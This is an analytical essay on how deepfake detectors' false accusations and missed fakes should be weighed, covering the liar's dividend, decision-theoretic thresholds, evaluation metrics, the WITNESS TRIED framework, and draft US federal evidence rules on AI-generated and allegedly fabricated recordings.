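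There is good reason to think that detectors make little difference to denial. Politicians were denying genuine recordings before convincing deepfakes were common. In 2017 Jim Fouts, a mayor in Michigan, called recordings of his offensive remarks "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed them. Schiff and colleagues also compared a claim of misinformation with a plain denial. The claim raised support by only 0.06 standard deviations more than the denial did, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17). If claiming misinformation adds so little to a plain denial, a screenshot of a detector's verdict may not add much either.

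Many people also reject unwelcome evidence when no detector has called it fake. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes two experiments from 2020 with 5,724 Americans, who were more likely to doubt a scandal if it hurt their own party, regardless of the supporting evidence. In the Iran and Israel cases, doubts about the Minab graves and Netanyahu's survival began without a known detector result. Taking away one excuse may also just lead people to another. Some people who insisted that Hemedti was dead said the videos showed a twin or a humanoid robot.

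This is a strong argument against blaming detectors for the existence of denial, but it doesn't show that their mistakes are harmless. If people needed no reason to believe a denial, Schiff and colleagues' participants would have accepted denials of video as readily as denials of text. They mostly didn't, so the quality of the evidence limits which false denials people believe, and a wrong verdict could make more of them believable.

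The liar's dividend also extends beyond loyal supporters. When politicians blamed their enemies for a written story, support rose by 0.28 standard deviations among people from their own party and by 0.17 among people from the other party. People from the other party had no partisan motive to excuse the politicians, and they are the most likely to be swayed by an apparently neutral verdict. Committed supporters may use the verdict mainly to answer critics.

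### Detectors as a defence against denial

A reliable detector can also help counter false claims that real evidence is fake, as when Hive's 0.1% scores supported the authenticity of photographs of sleeping National Guard troops. Schiff and colleagues found some evidence that authoritative checks can help. In one experiment, a claim of misinformation about a written scandal raised support by 0.08 standard deviations, but the gain disappeared when participants also saw a fact check rejecting the claim. A detector's "genuine" verdict might have a similar effect, although the fact check was a written statement, not a score.

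The value of a "genuine" verdict depends mainly on how many fakes the tool misses. In NewsGuard's audit, Sightengine cleared every genuine photograph but also ten of the 15 heavy edits, so its "genuine" verdict was only 1.5 times as likely for a genuine photograph as for a heavy edit. That is weak evidence against a claim that a picture is fake. In the larger test with old Flickr photographs, Hive missed 16% of the fakes, and its "genuine" verdict was about six times as likely for a genuine picture as for a fake. A tool that rarely calls genuine evidence fake gives liars few wrong verdicts to cite, but it can help rebut a false denial only if it also catches most fakes.

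The defender can search for a convenient verdict too. If the tools' errors were independent, then at the audit's miss rates, somebody who ran a heavily edited picture through all five would have an 82% to 85% chance of at least one "genuine" verdict. A selected screenshot of a "genuine" verdict is therefore even weaker evidence than one of a "fake" verdict. Both sides could strengthen their evidence by naming the tools before running them and publishing every result, along with the file they uploaded.

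### Testing a denial with and without a detector

Neither Schiff and colleagues nor Grohmann and colleagues showed participants a detector result. The experiments on labels and AI fact checks tested verdicts without a denial from the person accused. Hameleers and Marquart came closer by attributing a false deepfake accusation to a supposed fact-checker, but they did not compare it with the politician's own denial. It is plausible that wrong verdicts help liars by lowering belief in real evidence, but these experiments do not prove it.

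A direct test would use a genuine video and four randomly assigned groups:

| | No detector result | Screenshot of a wrong "fake" verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Politician says nothing** | Baseline | Verdict alone |
| **Politician calls the video a deepfake** | Denial alone | Denial and verdict |

The difference between the two groups in the bottom row would show how much the verdict adds to the effect of the denial. Comparing that difference with the one in the top row would show whether the verdict has a larger effect when somebody uses it to escape blame.

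The test would have to be large. If the verdict added 0.1 standard deviations, about half the effect of a denial on written scandals, researchers would need around 1,570 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a difference of that size between the two rows, they would need about 3,140 per group, or more than 12,500 people in all.

More groups would help explain the result. One group could see the same verdict from a named human expert, to separate the effect of a machine from that of any outside authority. Another could see the verdict without its percentage, and a third could see the results from all five tools instead of only the one that said "fake". The researchers should also include deepfakes that the politician truthfully denies, because a detector that helps liars may help innocent people more. They would need to ask separately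 whether the video is real and whether participants support the politician, since the earlier experiments suggest that a denial can change people's support without changing whether they believe the video.

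## How evaluation should weigh false accusations against missed fakes

A detector can expose a forgery that would have ruined an innocent person, but it can also wrongly call genuine evidence fake, giving a liar a verdict to cite. Anyone who chooses a detector or sets its threshold accepts more false accusations to miss fewer fakes, or the reverse. A formula from decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, shows what each choice implies about the relative harm of the two errors.

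### The cost of a tool's errors

Let b be the base rate of fakes, m the tool's miss rate and f its false accusation rate. Let M be the cost of one missed fake and F the cost of one false accusation. (The earlier formula for wrong accusations used capitals for rates, but here they stand for costs.) If correct verdicts cost nothing:

Expected cost per item = b × m × M + (1 − b) × f × F

A tool's average harm per item is the share of items that are missed fakes times the harm each one does, plus the share that are false accusations times the harm each of those does. These harms don't have to be measured in money, because only their ratio affects which tool is better. It is enough to judge that a false accusation is, say, twice as bad as a missed fake.

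The same costs determine the threshold. Suppose a well-calibrated system gives a picture a probability p of being fake. Calling it fake will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of that verdict is (1 − p) × F. The expected cost of calling it genuine is p × M. "Fake" is the cheaper verdict when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which rearranges to:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a false accusation and a missed fake are equally bad, the threshold for calling an item fake is a 50% probability that it is fake. If a false accusation is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%. A tool that reports "AI-generated" at 50% therefore treats the two errors as equally harmful, even if its developer never considered the question.

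The probability p has to reflect the share of fakes among the pictures the user checks, so a detector trained on equal numbers of real and fake pictures needs a higher threshold when most of those pictures are genuine. The last column of the table shows this threshold, assuming the detector was well calibrated in training and only the share of fakes has changed.

| Cost of a false accusation | Probability needed to say "fake" | Score needed if 5% of checked pictures are fake |
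|---|---|---|
| One ninth of a missed fake | 10% | 68% |
| Same as a missed fake | 50% | 95% |
| Nine times a missed fake | 90% | 99.4% |

### Two tools from the NewsGuard audit

In NewsGuard's audit of war photographs, AI or Not flagged one of 15 genuine pictures as fake (6.7%) and missed none of the 15 heavy edits. Sightengine flagged no genuine pictures but missed ten of the 15 heavy edits (67%). The table shows the harm their errors would cause per 1,000 pictures at those rates.

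| Share of fakes | Cost with AI or Not | Cost with Sightengine | Sightengine costs less if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66 F | 6.7 M | F is more than 0.10 M |
| 5% | 63 F | 33 M | F is more than 0.53 M |
| 20% | 53 F | 133 M | F is more than 2.5 M |
| 50% | 33 F | 333 M | F is more than 10 M |

For someone who considers the two errors equally bad, Sightengine is the better choice if 5% of the pictures are fake, and AI or Not is the better choice if half are. A ranking of the tools therefore means little unless it states the share of fakes and the weight given to each error.

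The formula can also show when a tool is worse than no tool. If 5% of pictures were fake, calling every picture genuine would do 50 M of harm per 1,000 pictures, while acting on AI or Not's verdicts would do 63 F. If the two errors were equally bad, a user who relied on AI or Not would do more harm than one who never checked. The tool would be worth using only if a false accusation were less than about 0.8 times as bad as a missed fake.

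These results depend on very few pictures. AI or Not's single error is consistent with an actual false accusation rate of about 1% to 30%. Across that range, the break-even point for 5% fakes falls from about 3 M to 0.1 M, even if every other figure is exactly right. Sightengine's actual false accusation rate may also be above zero.

The comparison also leaves out the lightly edited pictures. If they count as genuine, AI or Not's false accusation rate rises to 47% and Sightengine's to 13%. Sightengine then has the lower weighted error once F exceeds 0.11 times M if 5% of the pictures are fake, or 2 times M if 50% are. The definition of a fake can therefore change which tool does better, as can the choice of weights.

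### What common metrics assume about costs

Accuracy gives every error the same weight. It ranks tools by expected harm only if a false accusation does as much harm as a missed fake (F equals M) and the test contains the same share of fakes as the user's own pictures. Most tests of political deepfakes don't meet the second condition, because researchers build these tests by looking for fakes.

Lin and colleagues' tests of two commercial image tools show how much this matters. Incode was 91% accurate and Winston only 62%, though Incode rejected some of the images, so the two tools did not face quite the same test. Incode's published percentages imply that it wrongly flagged at least 24% of the genuine images it accepted, whereas Winston wrongly flagged about 6%. If 5% of a user's pictures were fake, Incode would give at least 225 wrong verdicts per 1,000 pictures and Winston about 81, despite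 Winston's lower accuracy in the test. Lin and colleagues warn that mostly fake test sets give developers a reason to make their tools flag too much.

The AUC ranks these two tools in the opposite order, at 53% for Incode and 86% for Winston. It is the average share of fakes a detector catches across all false accusation rates from 0% to 100%. Using it avoids choosing a threshold, but it gives settings no newsroom would accept as much weight as those a newsroom might use. False accusation rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of the average.

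Suppose detector A catches every fake when its threshold is low enough to flag 1% of genuine pictures, but catches none at any higher threshold. Detector B catches 90% of fakes without flagging any genuine picture, but does no better than chance at telling the other 10% from genuine pictures. A has the higher AUC, 99% against 95%. But if 5% of pictures are fake and the two errors are equally bad, the least harm A can do is 9.5 M per 1,000 pictures, where M is the harm from one missed fake, and the least B can do is 5 M. If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed fake, A's minimum rises to 50 M, because its best setting is then to flag nothing, while B's stays at 5 M.

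Another common measure is the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of genuine items a detector wrongly flags equals the share of fakes it misses. It ignores how many items of each kind there are. If the scores for genuine and fake items are mirror images of each other, that threshold gives the least total harm only when b × M equals (1 − b) × F. With 5% fakes, a user who adopted it would be treating a missed fake as 19 times as harmful as a false accusation. Choosing a threshold by balanced accuracy, which gives the error rates on genuine and fake items equal weight, implies the same ratio.

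The equal error rate has one advantage for someone who has no idea how many fakes to expect. If the two errors are equally harmful, the expected harm at that threshold is the same whatever the base rate.

### Results that users can weigh for themselves

An evaluator can avoid deciding how harmful each error is by fixing a low false accusation rate and reporting how many fakes each tool misses at that rate. This lets readers compare tools at a setting someone might use. On the GenImage benchmark, the detector SimLBR missed 15% of fakes when set to flag 5% of genuine photographs, and 26% when set to flag 1%. The stricter setting does less harm overall if a false accusation is more than about 0.14 times as harmful as a missed fake when 5% of the images are fake, or more than 2.75 times as harmful when 50% are. A buyer needs the error rates at both settings to work this out, and an AUC does not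 provide them.

Choosing the fixed rate still requires a judgement about how much harm each kind of error does. A limit of 1% may be too loose for a platform that checks a billion genuine pictures and unnecessarily strict for a bank that can phone the customer. An evaluator also needs to test about 300 genuine items without a single error to show, with 95% confidence, that a tool's false accusation rate is below 1%.

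Likelihood ratios are more useful to someone who already has a verdict and wants to know what to make of it. For a "fake" verdict:

Likelihood ratio = (1 − m) ÷ f

The likelihood ratio is the share of fakes a detector flags divided by the share of genuine items it flags. The user multiplies this ratio by the prior odds that the item is fake, and should call it fake only if the result exceeds F ÷ M, the harm of a false accusation divided by the harm of a missed fake. In the NewsGuard audit, ScamAI caught 80% of heavy edits and flagged 40% of genuine photographs, a ratio of 2. That raises a 5% probability that an item is fake to only about 10%, so the user should call it fake only if a missed fake would be more than nine times as bad as a false accusation. AI or Not's ratio of 15 raises a 5% probability to 44%, and a 50% probability to 94%.

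The ratio separates the strength of the evidence, which a tester can measure, from the prior suspicion and the costs, which depend on the case. But it can give false confidence when the sample is small. Sightengine flagged no genuine photographs in the audit, so its measured ratio is infinite. The audit can't rule out a false accusation rate of 20%, however, which would make the ratio only about 1.7. Evaluators should publish a range and warn users that a ratio of 15 does not mean the odds are 15 to 1 that the picture is fake.

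### When a tool should decline to answer

A tool that must always choose between "fake" and "genuine" will guess on files too poor to analyse. Allowing it to answer "inconclusive" can reduce the harm, but that answer may also take up an expert's time, delay a news report or prolong doubt about a witness. Let U be the harm from an inconclusive answer. "Fake" is then the best verdict only if p is above 1 − U ÷ F, and "genuine" only if p is below U ÷ M. Between those two values, the tool should answer "inconclusive".

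Suppose a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed fake, and an inconclusive result is a fifth as bad as a missed fake. The tool should return "fake" only when the probability that the evidence is fake is above about 98%, and "genuine" only when it is below 20%. If the two errors are equally bad and an inconclusive result is still a fifth as bad, the limits are 80% and 20%. If F, M and U are the harms of a false accusation, a missed fake and an inconclusive result, the inconclusive option stops being useful once U reaches F × M ÷ (F + M), because one of the two definite verdicts then always has an expected harm no greater than U.

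An evaluation has to count and penalize inconclusive results, so that a tool gains no unfair advantage by declining to judge difficult files. The evaluator should report the share of inconclusive results separately for genuine and fake items, because a tool that often declines to judge genuine phone footage but rarely declines to judge fakes would leave mostly honest people under suspicion.

The harm from an "inconclusive" result also depends on who sees it. A fact-checker can treat it as a reason to look for the original file, but in a public dispute, someone who wants to deny the evidence may present it as proof that even the experts have doubts. A more careful result would include what the tool looked for, what it found and whether the file was good enough for the test.

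Even specialists often can't give a definite answer. No reliable result was reached in 36% of Deepfakes Rapid Response Force cases, which WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* attributes to factors such as poor media quality or unrepresentative training data. In one case from Sudan's civil war, the experts received what seemed to be a walkie-talkie conversation. According to anlen and Wojciak, the detection models could not analyse it conclusively because radio conversations are often at a different frequency from the recordings used in training. Poor recordings also led to inconclusive results in Nigeria, Uganda and Venezuela.

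A public tool that always answers "real" or "fake" will give definite verdicts on recordings like these if someone uploads them.

### What TRIED measures

The 36% figure helped motivate WITNESS's framework for judging detection tools, TRIED (Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection). To develop it, anlen and Wojciak examined the force's cases from March 2023 to April 2025 and interviewed its experts and the fact-checkers they had helped. They argue that accuracy alone is a poor basis for judging whether a tool will be useful to a journalist with a compressed file, a slow connection and a recording in a language the developers ignored.

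The framework covers six areas:

- performance on the kind of media that people actually share
- clear explanations of results and limitations
- access for the intended users, including cost and technical skill
- fairness across languages, regions and groups of people
- regular updates, and withdrawal of tools that nobody maintains
- use alongside other ways of verifying media

Several parts of it concern false accusations. A tool should avoid the labels "real" and "fake", and should still give the user helpful information when its result is inconclusive. Developers should test it on genuine media that people have falsely called AI-generated. The fairness requirement matters because false accusations may affect some groups more than others. Experts told anlen and Wojciak that popular detectors had learned mostly from white faces, and that this made content showing other people more likely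 to be labelled fake. An average false accusation rate would hide this difference, so an evaluator should calculate the expected cost separately for each group.

The framework sets no maximum for either error rate and gives no method for weighing one against the other. Developers score their own tools on a checklist worth up to 177 points, and anlen and Wojciak call a tool that gets more than 143 "truly effective". Most of the points reward good practice, such as consulting diverse experts or publishing performance figures, whatever those figures are. The testing stage is worth 24 points, so a tool with no points for testing could still reach 153. A developer who answered every item with a justified "to do" would get two thirds of the maximum, enough for a rating of "moderately effective".

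TRIED is therefore more useful for deciding what to ask a vendor than for deciding whether to believe a verdict. It can reveal problems that error rates miss, such as an effective tool that a local newsroom can't afford, but it needs to be used alongside measured error rates. WITNESS's *Response to NIST’s AI Standards “Zero Drafts” Pilot Project* (2025) asks the US standards agency to set minimum effectiveness requirements that reflect real conditions, but proposes no numbers.

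### Which error does more harm

For war crimes evidence and journalism, there is a strong case that false accusations are worse than missed fakes. A victim may have only one recording and no safe way to return to the scene for another. Wrongly calling it fake gives the perpetrator an excuse, and whoever is accused of faking it may have to prove that they didn't. anlen and Wojciak describe a Ghanaian vice-presidential candidate who dismissed a genuine video of his speech as a deepfake. The force's experts concluded that the video was authentic but struggled to provide evidence for that conclusion. Later checks of the place, the weather or the source can still catch a missed fake.

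Criminal law has a well-known precedent for weighting errors unequally. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that is taken literally to mean that a false accusation is ten times as bad as a missed fake, the probability that evidence is fake would have to be at least 91% to justify an accusation.

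A missed fake can also hurt genuine victims. If a human rights group publishes evidence of a massacre that never happened, its opponents can use the mistake to dismiss everything else it has documented. Fabricated atrocity footage can provoke revenge attacks. These harms rule out accepting any number of missed fakes to avoid one false accusation, though they don't show that the two errors are equally bad.

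Fraud is the clearest case for giving missed fakes more weight than false accusations. If a bank suspects that a caller's voice is cloned, it can ring the customer back on a known number. If the call costs $10 and a successful fraud costs $10,000, the call is worth making whenever the chance of fraud is above about 0.1%, even if the voice is very probably genuine. Freezing the account would require much stronger evidence, because it could leave an innocent customer unable to pay rent.

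Sexual deepfakes also justify a low threshold for some actions, such as hiding an image for a day while someone reviews it. A fake left online may keep spreading, and the person shown can't easily undo the damage. Briefly hiding a genuine picture usually does much less harm. But authenticity may not be the right test here, because a real intimate picture shared without consent can be just as harmful as a fake. A platform should not leave such a picture online just because a detector judged it genuine.

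Election hoaxes are harder to classify. A fake recording released the night before a vote may do its damage before anyone can expose it, which is a reason to flag suspicious material quickly. But a false accusation against a genuine recording of corruption would be just as hard to correct in time. The deadline makes both errors worse, so it isn't a reason to weigh either more heavily. A temporary notice that the source is unconfirmed would carry less risk than a "deepfake" label.

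These examples support setting separate weights for each use, and often for each action. A newsroom could use a low threshold to decide which pictures to send to a specialist and a very high one to decide which to call fake in print. Lin and colleagues also doubt that one balance between false accusations and missed fakes can suit social media moderation, forensic analysis and journalism. They point out that users would need to know which items are real and which are fake to adjust a threshold themselves, and they rarely do.

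Per-use weights have two weaknesses. After seeing the results, a vendor could choose the weights that make its product look best. The people who set the weights may also not be the ones who suffer from the errors, as when a platform saves money on moderation by wrongly removing a witness's video. Evaluators can address the first problem by stating the weights before the test and publishing both error rates at several thresholds. To address the second, they should ask people harmed by false accusations and people harmed by missed fakes how much harm each kind of error does.

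The operators of a free public website can't know why someone has uploaded a picture, so they need a default. Most users probably check more genuine pictures than fakes, and any user can post a screenshot of the result. Both are reasons to display "AI-generated" only when the evidence is strong, and to present weaker signs of AI as grounds for further checking.

### When lawyers call real recordings deepfakes

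Courts have to settle disputes about authenticity, and their rules determine who bears the risk of an error. Several litigants have already tried to cast doubt on recordings by citing the general possibility of deepfakes.

In 2023 the family of Walter Huang, who had died in a crash while using Tesla's Autopilot, wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded statements about the system's safety. Tesla's lawyers replied that Musk couldn't remember the details and was a frequent target of deepfakes. The California judge, Evette Pennypacker, objected that this would let famous people avoid responsibility for their public statements. She tentatively ordered Musk to testify about whether he had made the recorded statements. Lawyers for Guy Reffitt and Joshua Doolin, who faced charges over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, also suggested that AI might have created or altered video evidence.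 The courts convicted both men.

US federal courts currently set a low bar for admitting a recording. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering it needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party says it is. Testimony from someone who was there is usually enough. The jury then decides whether to believe the recording. This lets in most genuine recordings but relies on jurors to catch fakes. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) summarises a forthcoming article that questions whether the people deciding authenticity can tell genuine from synthetic media well enough for this to work.

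A draft Rule 901(c) would add a procedure for alleged deepfakes. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, describes two steps:

1. The party challenging the item must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone fabricated all or part of it with generative AI.
2. If the challenger succeeds, the proponent must convince the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic.

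The first step would stop a party from forcing an expensive inquiry just by saying "deepfake". It would also raise the base rate of fakes among the recordings examined, because judges would examine only those that someone had a specific reason to doubt.

The second step resembles a threshold of 50%, which treats excluding a genuine recording and admitting a fake as equally harmful. Wrongly excluding a genuine recording may be more harmful, because the jury never sees it, whereas the other side can still attack a wrongly admitted fake before the jury. This favours a threshold above 50% for exclusion. The committee demands more from the proponent because deepfakes are cheap to make and increasingly difficult for jurors to detect, so the jury may provide little protection. An honest witness may also vouch for a fake, so the draft note warns that a witness's testimony would not ordinarily be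 enough at the second step.

The harm also depends on who offers the recording. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual evidence. A person was indicted over events that had never happened, and prosecutors later had the case dismissed. Nobody has established that AI made the evidence, but the case shows that a missed fake can endanger an innocent defendant. If the defendant offers the recording, wrongly excluding it could remove the best proof of innocence. Weighing false accusations against missed fakes the same way for all criminal evidence would not reflect this difference.

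General attacks on recordings would remain possible, but according to the committee's note, judges can already limit them. In *United States v. Peterson*, a federal appeals court let a trial judge exclude a demonstration of how easily a text message could be faked, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy*, a federal court in New York overturned a judgment for the defence after its lawyer had called the plaintiff's videos "manufactured" without basis.

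### Whether a detector's verdict would be enough

The draft rule does not specify whether a detector's verdict could satisfy the first step. Brinsa reports that Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the committee, has proposed a list of facts that might support a challenge, including missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, compression artefacts, the lack of an original file and gaps in the record of who has held the evidence.

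Some of these facts are weak evidence on their own. A genuine video downloaded from social media may well have no metadata, heavy compression and no original file. If those features are about as common in genuine videos as in fakes, their likelihood ratio is close to one. A judge who too readily accepted them as evidence of fakery would make ordinary phone footage easy to challenge, and people without lawyers or technical help would struggle most to respond. An independent record that contradicts the video would usually be much stronger evidence.

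Another draft, Rule 707, would apply to AI output, such as a detector's score, that a party offers at trial without an expert. The party would have to show that the method was reliable and had been reliably applied in this case, as an expert witness must. Under the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' May 2026 revision, the party would ordinarily need an expert to show this, although the court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Under the draft note, judges should consider whether the system has been validated in conditions similar to the case and whether independent evaluators have had access to it.

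Those questions suit detectors, because an accuracy figure from sharp studio portraits would not validate a verdict on a dark, compressed video of a street. But Rule 707 might not keep a weak verdict out of the first step of a deepfake challenge. Most evidence rules do not bind judges when they decide preliminary questions about admissibility, so a judge might consider a score that the jury could not hear. Judges could stop challengers from presenting only the tool that labeled the file fake by requiring them to disclose every tool tried, every result and the exact file uploaded.

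### The federal rules in late 2026

Neither rule had taken effect by early December 2026. The committee had published an earlier version of Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association wrote that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Others thought a rule was premature, and most found the term "machine-generated" evidence too broad. In May 2026 the committee narrowed the rule to "artificial intelligence" and added a duty to give notice, but it postponed a second round of comments until it had consulted technical experts.

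Rule 901(c) is at an earlier stage. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) describes it as "prepared, but not approved". The committee thinks the problem is still too rare to justify a change, but is keeping the text ready because federal rulemaking takes years. On 15 October the committee heard from a panel that included Hany Farid, V.S. Subrahmanian and representatives of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI's Shira Anderson said she did not believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future. Five days later, Brinsa still described the rule as an unapproved working draft. According to an undated summary of Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

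Ontario is moving faster. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that the province's Civil Rules Committee was drafting rules on both AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and expected to have the text in November.

The US committee's decision to wait rests partly on a survey that the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, ran in January 2026. Of the 931 judges who responded, 15 said a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake, and most of those 15 had seen this only once. The survey is good evidence that such challenges were rare in federal courts, but it leaves out fakes that nobody questioned and doesn't show how many of the challenged items were genuine. A follow-up survey could ask how each challenge ended, what evidence supported it and whether anyone later established the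 truth. If most of the challenged items proved genuine, the committee would have reason to make the first step of its draft more demanding.
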